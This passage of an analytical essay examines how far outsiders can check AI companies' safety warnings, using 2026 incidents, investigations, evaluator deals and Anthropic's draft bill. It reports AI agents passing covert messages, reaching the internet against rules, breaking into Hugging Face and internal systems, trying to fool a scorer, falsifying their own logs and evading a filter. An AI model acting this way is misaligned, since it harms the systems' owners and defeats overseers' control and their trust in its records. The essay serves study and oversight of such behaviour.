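In this example, what the insider has seen more than triples the estimate, so his forecast is better informed than the outsider's. Using the specialist's view of the last step then divides the estimate by twenty. A listener who hears "more than 10%" from an insider should therefore ask what he assumed about the last step and whom he consulted.

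## What insiders can see and whether outsiders can check it

An insider's advantage on the early steps of that argument depends on what people at the companies know. Dated records from several incidents in 2026 show when staff learned that their own systems had done something dangerous, when the public learned it, and how much outsiders could confirm.

### When the companies knew

The fullest record is of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates for the events inside OpenAI, including some before the break-in. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates on which Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic made their public disclosures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed in a conference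 talk on 5 August that its agents had been sending each other secret messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another independent research group, examined part of the record.

A dash in the table means that Lau and colleagues do not say.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Public knew | Who told the public | Who outside checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
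| OpenAI's agents pass messages and reach the internet without permission | May | About 26 May (one team) | 5 August | OpenAI | METR heard of it from staff but did not examine it |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal system | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June, confirmed 5 July | 5 August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood saw one transcript |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, METR and Redwood |
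| OpenAI's agents break into OpenAI's own infrastructure | 13 to 19 July | Alert on 19 July | 5 August | OpenAI | CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI hired |
| Anthropic's models break into three companies during tests | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic | – |

Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff connected the break-in to their tests only on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By then Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials and found OpenAI's hostname in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. So for four days OpenAI had logs of the attack but knew no more than the public about who was behind it.

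OpenAI had warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over. Even then, according to the technical report, the agents' message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

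The May episode supports the argument from access, because some of OpenAI's staff knew about it roughly ten weeks before the public did. But those who knew were one team and a few people on call, not the executives who give interviews. A journalist who asked a senior executive in early July whether agents were secretly working together might have got an honest but mistaken denial.

In large organisations, staff often know about problems that their leaders don't. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, say that the people who carry out a company's safety rules know things that nearly everyone else doesn't, including senior managers, the board and many employees. They also cite research on auditing in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management. Outside reviewers can therefore help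 a company's leaders as well as the public, as long as staff feel free to talk to them.

Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's admission and said that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones more than three months late. If the three breached companies had never noticed, Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the information, although OpenAI's admission may have prompted it to search its records. How candid Anthropic was depends mostly on when it found out, and the table does not include that date.

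### The outside investigation

OpenAI is the only source for when it knew. It asked METR and Redwood to study how the agents behaved, but excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the study. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Fortune gives the start of the period as 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from then or later.

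OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then had them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

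The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. To estimate how much they were missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack, but Hugging Face had its own records. Outsiders have therefore confirmed OpenAI's admission that its agents did this, using evidence from both the attackers' side and the target's.

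The outsiders disagreed with the company about the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models were after the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as theirs, still describes an attempt to steal the solution. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Motive matters because an agent looking for answers may stop once it has them, while one that wants to deceive its examiners is more worrying. Although the insiders had more data and more time, their first account of the motive was not the best one.

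METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It also limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

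METR's relationship with the companies was probably a bigger influence than money. The investigators write that METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They say this conflict of interest affected some judgement calls in drafting and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that legislators consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

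The logs were hard to trust because the agents had researched how to falsify their own records, believing that a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but a thorough forgery might have left no trace.

There was also too much material for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. It once summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their counts and quotations are more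 reliable than their impressions of what the agents were like.

### Claims that outsiders couldn't check

On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system that the agents had been using as a message board. OpenAI told the investigators that nothing critical to the incident had happened on the old system between 26 June and the switch. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and none of the messages, so they could only repeat OpenAI's assurance. If staff preserved the old system's storage, as the technical report says, someone may still be able to test the claim.

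OpenAI also said the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. The investigators could not check whether it had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models.

A company's figure for how much of its research AI performs is harder to check than either of these, because no victim has records to compare it with. Only the company knows who did which piece of work, and it decides what counts as work done by AI.

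METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) evaluates Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic made the argument in its February Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic gave the reviewers a version of the report with five passages that it cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could compare this material with its own estimates of how long a task the models can complete, but those estimates measure what a model can do in a test, not how much of the work at Anthropic it was doing.

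### What evaluators see before a release

Most outside testing is more limited. OpenAI began giving outsiders early versions of its models with GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5's abilities, including hacking, deception and laboratory planning, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. For its o3 model, outside assessors received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

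The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so the institute has a kind of independence that a contractor lacks. But it can't choose what it tests if a company can decline to submit a model, as Anthropic reportedly did in September.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why late testing is not enough. A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also realise they are being tested. Apollo was working towards a role as an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with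 about the same access as an employee, so it had something to gain from the argument. The July dates still support the argument, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

Some outsiders had already seen unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This pilot covered a single month, and OpenAI says its agents started misusing its systems about eight weeks after that month ended.

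The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigator needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI had many transcripts and some interviews, but their remit largely excluded how the research model was trained. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted that model before they arrived, which was a sensible safety measure but made the behaviour harder to reproduce.

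### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

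Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a finding that frontier models are unsafe to use would hurt that business.

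Anthropic gave METR better terms in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, slightly overstates METR's independence by saying that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, since Anthropic can still remove particular facts, though everyone will know that it has.

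On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the best-documented arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its findings without approval, with narrow redactions it can challenge |
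| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
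| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The dash stands for terms that Mowshowitz does not give. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from the companies for assessments like the Hugging Face one. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, NDTV reports. An evaluator that refuses a fee can still want the company to invite it back, so who pays matters less than one might expect. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to someone familiar with them.

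Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits how far insiders can act as witnesses. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team saw a warning sign in May and nobody acted. If no document confirms this and OpenAI won't attest to it, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to attest to something.

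The clause is reasonable, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it also means that what staff say in private reaches the public mainly when it agrees with the records or with the company. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee who wants to go further has to speak out personally, with uncertain protection from whistleblower law.

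Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves some praise for doing this voluntarily. But he says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that refuses that much money is probably not overly deferential to OpenAI, but it is still odd for an independent assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

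### The September paper and its authors

Insiders and outsiders have also written together. On 28 September, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, published a paper on whether automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. The paper warns that AI could soon speed up its own development. Alan Chan of GovAI is the lead author. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, names his colleague Sam Manning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the co-authors.

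Outside authors make the warning harder to dismiss as advertising, though co-writing a text isn't independent confirmation of it. Pachocki and Clark can know how much of the research at their companies AI already does. Chan, Hinton and Bengio depend on what the companies tell them or publish to know that, but they can judge whether the reasoning that follows from it is sound.

The day after publication, Chan and Manning briefed reporters in Washington, mostly about problems they said were already happening. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said of the companies. He said that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing, and that staff run them with some safeguards off. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name one.

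The companies' statements support him on the safeguards. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" them in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to measure the most its models could do. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies.

Chan also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. A figure in OpenAI's technical report makes this plausible. After the incident, OpenAI staff measured how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during the same hacking test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A test of the product could therefore look reassuring even if the same model was dangerous in the laboratory. Nobody outside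 OpenAI has reported repeating the measurement, but a company that wanted to hide this difference would probably not have published it.

Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to cover their tracks, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". Wijk and colleagues had reported both problems a month earlier. In Gioino's report of the briefing, neither man claimed to have seen anything inside the companies himself. Chan's case for distrusting the companies relies largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted, and on an investigation that OpenAI invited. Chan would have found it harder to criticise a company that had disclosed less.

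## Whether warning has cost the companies or paid them

Chan based his case against the companies mostly on their own admissions. Their actions are separate evidence, and an action that lost them money is more convincing than one that didn't. A costly signal is an act too expensive for an insincere person to imitate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

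A firm that warns about AI risk could be one of two kinds. A sincere firm believes its warnings and will lose money to act on them. A firm that uses fear for gain warns to attract customers, investors or favourable rules, and loses interest once the warnings get expensive. If both kinds are equally likely to do something, seeing a firm do it doesn't help show which kind it is. The last column of the ledger is a judgement, explained below.

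| Act in 2026 | A sincere firm | A firm using fear for gain | What a listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training (August, September) | Would pause | Would probably pause too, after public incidents | Little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Would shelve it | Would try to sell it, unless it feared lawsuits | Something in OpenAI's favour |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments (August) | Would pause | Would probably pause too, after its own break-ins | Little |
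| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Might, if rivals would not stop | Would, once the pledge began to matter | Something against Anthropic |
| Six companies sign the White House accord (September) | Would sign | Would sign | Nothing |
| Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown (September) | Would call for it | Would too, if it was ahead | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic delays using new models for AI research by 14 days (November) | Would probably wait longer | Would accept a short wait | Almost nothing |
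| Anthropic circulates a bill that makes a model hard to stop (October) | Would want an easier brake, unless it distrusted the government | Would circulate it | Something against Anthropic |
| Anthropic lists existential risk in its prospectus (October) | Would list it | Would list it on its lawyers' advice | Nothing |

### The pauses and the shelved model

In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, so the pause probably did it little harm with customers.

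The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

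Altman said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. With victims and regulators watching, a company would pause whether it feared for humanity or for its reputation. The pause was also of some use to OpenAI. When the Associated Press was asking what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that OpenAI had recently stopped training its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times.

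The shelved model is better evidence. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders could have learned of those results only from someone at OpenAI. Holding the model back probably cost the company a lot of money, though the exact amount is unknown. A source told Reuters that OpenAI's growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was also looking for investors when it gave up the successor.

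OpenAI had a selfish reason to hold the model back as well. By October eight states were suing the company, and they wanted a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Another model that ignored its limits would have made OpenAI's legal troubles worse. Suppose a listener thinks the two kinds of firm equally likely, and that a sincere one would shelve such a model with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. With these invented numbers, the listener's belief that OpenAI is sincere rises to

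(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

Anthropic's own pause hurt the company less, as far as outsiders can tell. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. A month earlier it had admitted that its models broke into three companies during such tests. By late September it had released a new version of its Opus model, ten days after Amodei called for a slower industry, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

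US export controls forced a longer interruption to Anthropic's sales. The company suspended access to two models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic deserves no credit for obeying an order, but the government's hostility counts against the cynical theory that the company warns about AI to win favours from this administration. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax".

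Spending on safety is a steadier measure than pauses. Business Standard reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That looks small given that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. But much safety work needs people more than chips, and one week is limited evidence.

### Promises and state laws

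In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to safeguards for its stronger models. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the publication Transformer, reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge placed little burden on the company while models were weak, and Anthropic withdrew it when models were becoming strong enough for it to matter.

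A sincere firm could still have made this change. If rivals continue, a company that stops alone leaves the frontier to firms that may care less about safety. But every company in the race can make this argument, and could use it to excuse almost anything it does to avoid falling behind.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't help distinguish between the firms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September and promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Nvidia signed even though its chief executive thinks there has been too much alarm about AI.

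A binding law is a better test. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for guarding against catastrophic harm. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation fifteen months earlier, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on what the state could do before harm happened. After legislators softened the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Musk publicly supported it, although it would have covered his company. Newsom vetoed the bill.

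OpenAI's opposition is consistent with preferring to talk about regulation rather than be regulated, but also with sincerely wanting a single national rule. Critics could tell which by seeing what national rule OpenAI will accept. They can already do this with Anthropic, because it wrote one.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei first set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

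He then proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company embeds outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

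Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

Only the first step costs Anthropic anything if no rival agrees to it. The second could even protect its position. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier, and firms in front lose least when everyone slows down together. Amodei makes the same point when he writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means to reassure rivals, but a cynic could cite the phrase as evidence of self-interest.

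Amodei's explanation for changing his mind about a pause is suspiciously convenient, though it may be right. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so extra time would be useful. But in 2023 Anthropic was also a young company with $41 million in revenue and rivals to catch. The strength of the essay's technical argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so outside researchers can judge it without deciding what Amodei's motives are.

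The plan would also restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has little reason to join Amodei's third step when he wants to keep it behind.

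In November Amodei added a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. He calls this a "first small step" and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it so inadequate that he can hardly find words. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous levels of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, whereas Amodei wrote of an extra "year or two" in his first essay. Even 84 days overstates the delay, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

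Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have no way to check what would change his mind, and Anthropic has already taken back one promise to pause.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately offering a draft federal law to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft turned the company's June policy framework into a bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to the law firm Baker Botts's summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered evaluators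 would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The framework behind the draft applies only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Start-ups would not be covered, which fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants rules only giants can afford. Baker Botts describes nothing like Yandle's warning signs, such as exemptions for existing producers. Anthropic would instead benefit from having one federal law, which it had helped to write, replace several state laws that it hadn't.

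Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it foresaw that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would, in the near term, kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything. This seems too strong, because the threshold concerns the risk a model poses, and a break-in that did little damage can still be evidence of a large risk. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, also says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. He defends the threshold figures as copied from California law, but accepts that it is probably time to reconsider them.

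The bill would let only the Department of Commerce seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and would bar all other federal agencies from suspending one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how hard it would be to get an order. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, and the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would owe the department no deference. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would be enough, because the draft refers to a "present or impending" danger. Hubinger's forecast, which is spread over a decade, would probably not be enough.

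Cimino's defence is that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the government made it withdraw two models in June. Wiblin also thinks hostile officials would use any discretion to extract political concessions. Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He credits Anthropic with one big improvement on earlier proposals, letting a court also halt a model that a company uses only internally.

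Under the draft, states could no longer require companies to publish safety plans and tests, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin says this would override most of the flagship AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also mentions the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it doesn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep the power. Wiblin suspects that the drafters meant to remove that power, which is plausible because the clause has no other obvious purpose.

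Anthropic had previously taken a different position. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. In June 2026, the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That makes the strength of its own draft important. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

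Cimino says overriding state law should be "scalpel-like" and promises a rewrite that leaves states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in requiring that companies be able to shut models down. The draft already left in place state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He also says the draft was an early text for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for that bill. According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and blamed communication.

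Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same federal court, which would help to clarify Anthropic's motives. A company that only feared abuse by the Trump administration should accept this, because a judge would still decide, while a company that wanted to be hard to stop would resist. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic's promised changes did not give states any power to halt training or release.

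Amodei's November essay is stricter than the October draft. He asks for speed limits on self-improvement, presents his principles as a minimum, and opposes broad limits on state laws. Criticism may have moved him, but the politics had also changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. A weak bill had become much less likely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by asking for a stronger one.

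### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters, which saw a draft in September, found that few if any public companies had told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. The risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

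The law explains much of this. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement misstated or omitted something important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they checked the document carefully. A warning that turns out to be unnecessary carries no similar penalty. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of and word each one with care. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, as saying that such long lists are common.

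Before the filing, the newsletter The State of AI expected it to be revealing. It argued that Anthropic had risked little by talking about existential risk, and that officers and directors would now have to sign a statement about it. But the incentive to be careful discourages candour. After a senior Anthropic researcher had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, omitting the subject would have helped anyone who later sued. The warning also applies only if safeguards are poor, and it gives no probability. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, expects the wording to matter for later listings. If OpenAI's lawyers copy it next year, the warning will be even less informative.

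Other passages are more useful to investors because they are specific and unflattering. Anthropic writes that models may notice when it is testing them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also says that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In another passage, it says that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could lead to public anger at Anthropic and sweeping regulation of it. That risk gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want safety rules that is unrelated to regulatory capture.

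The prospectus is in tension with Amodei's essay. The company says that customers' spending depends on new models and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI, even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

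Investors weren't put off by Anthropic's warnings. The company sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million and priced them above the range it had first set, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Prospective buyers had lowered their valuation during October and November, but The Paypers connects this to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. It is impossible to say whether the warnings helped or hurt the price, because we don't know what it would have been without them.

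The listing makes future caution more expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The total equals about thirteen years of sales at third-quarter revenue. Revenue is growing fast and the company has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can survive a delayed model. But it has to keep selling more AI to pay for the computers it has ordered. SAN adds that analysts may treat a cautious decision as a sign that Anthropic is falling behind OpenAI.

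### The people who reassure

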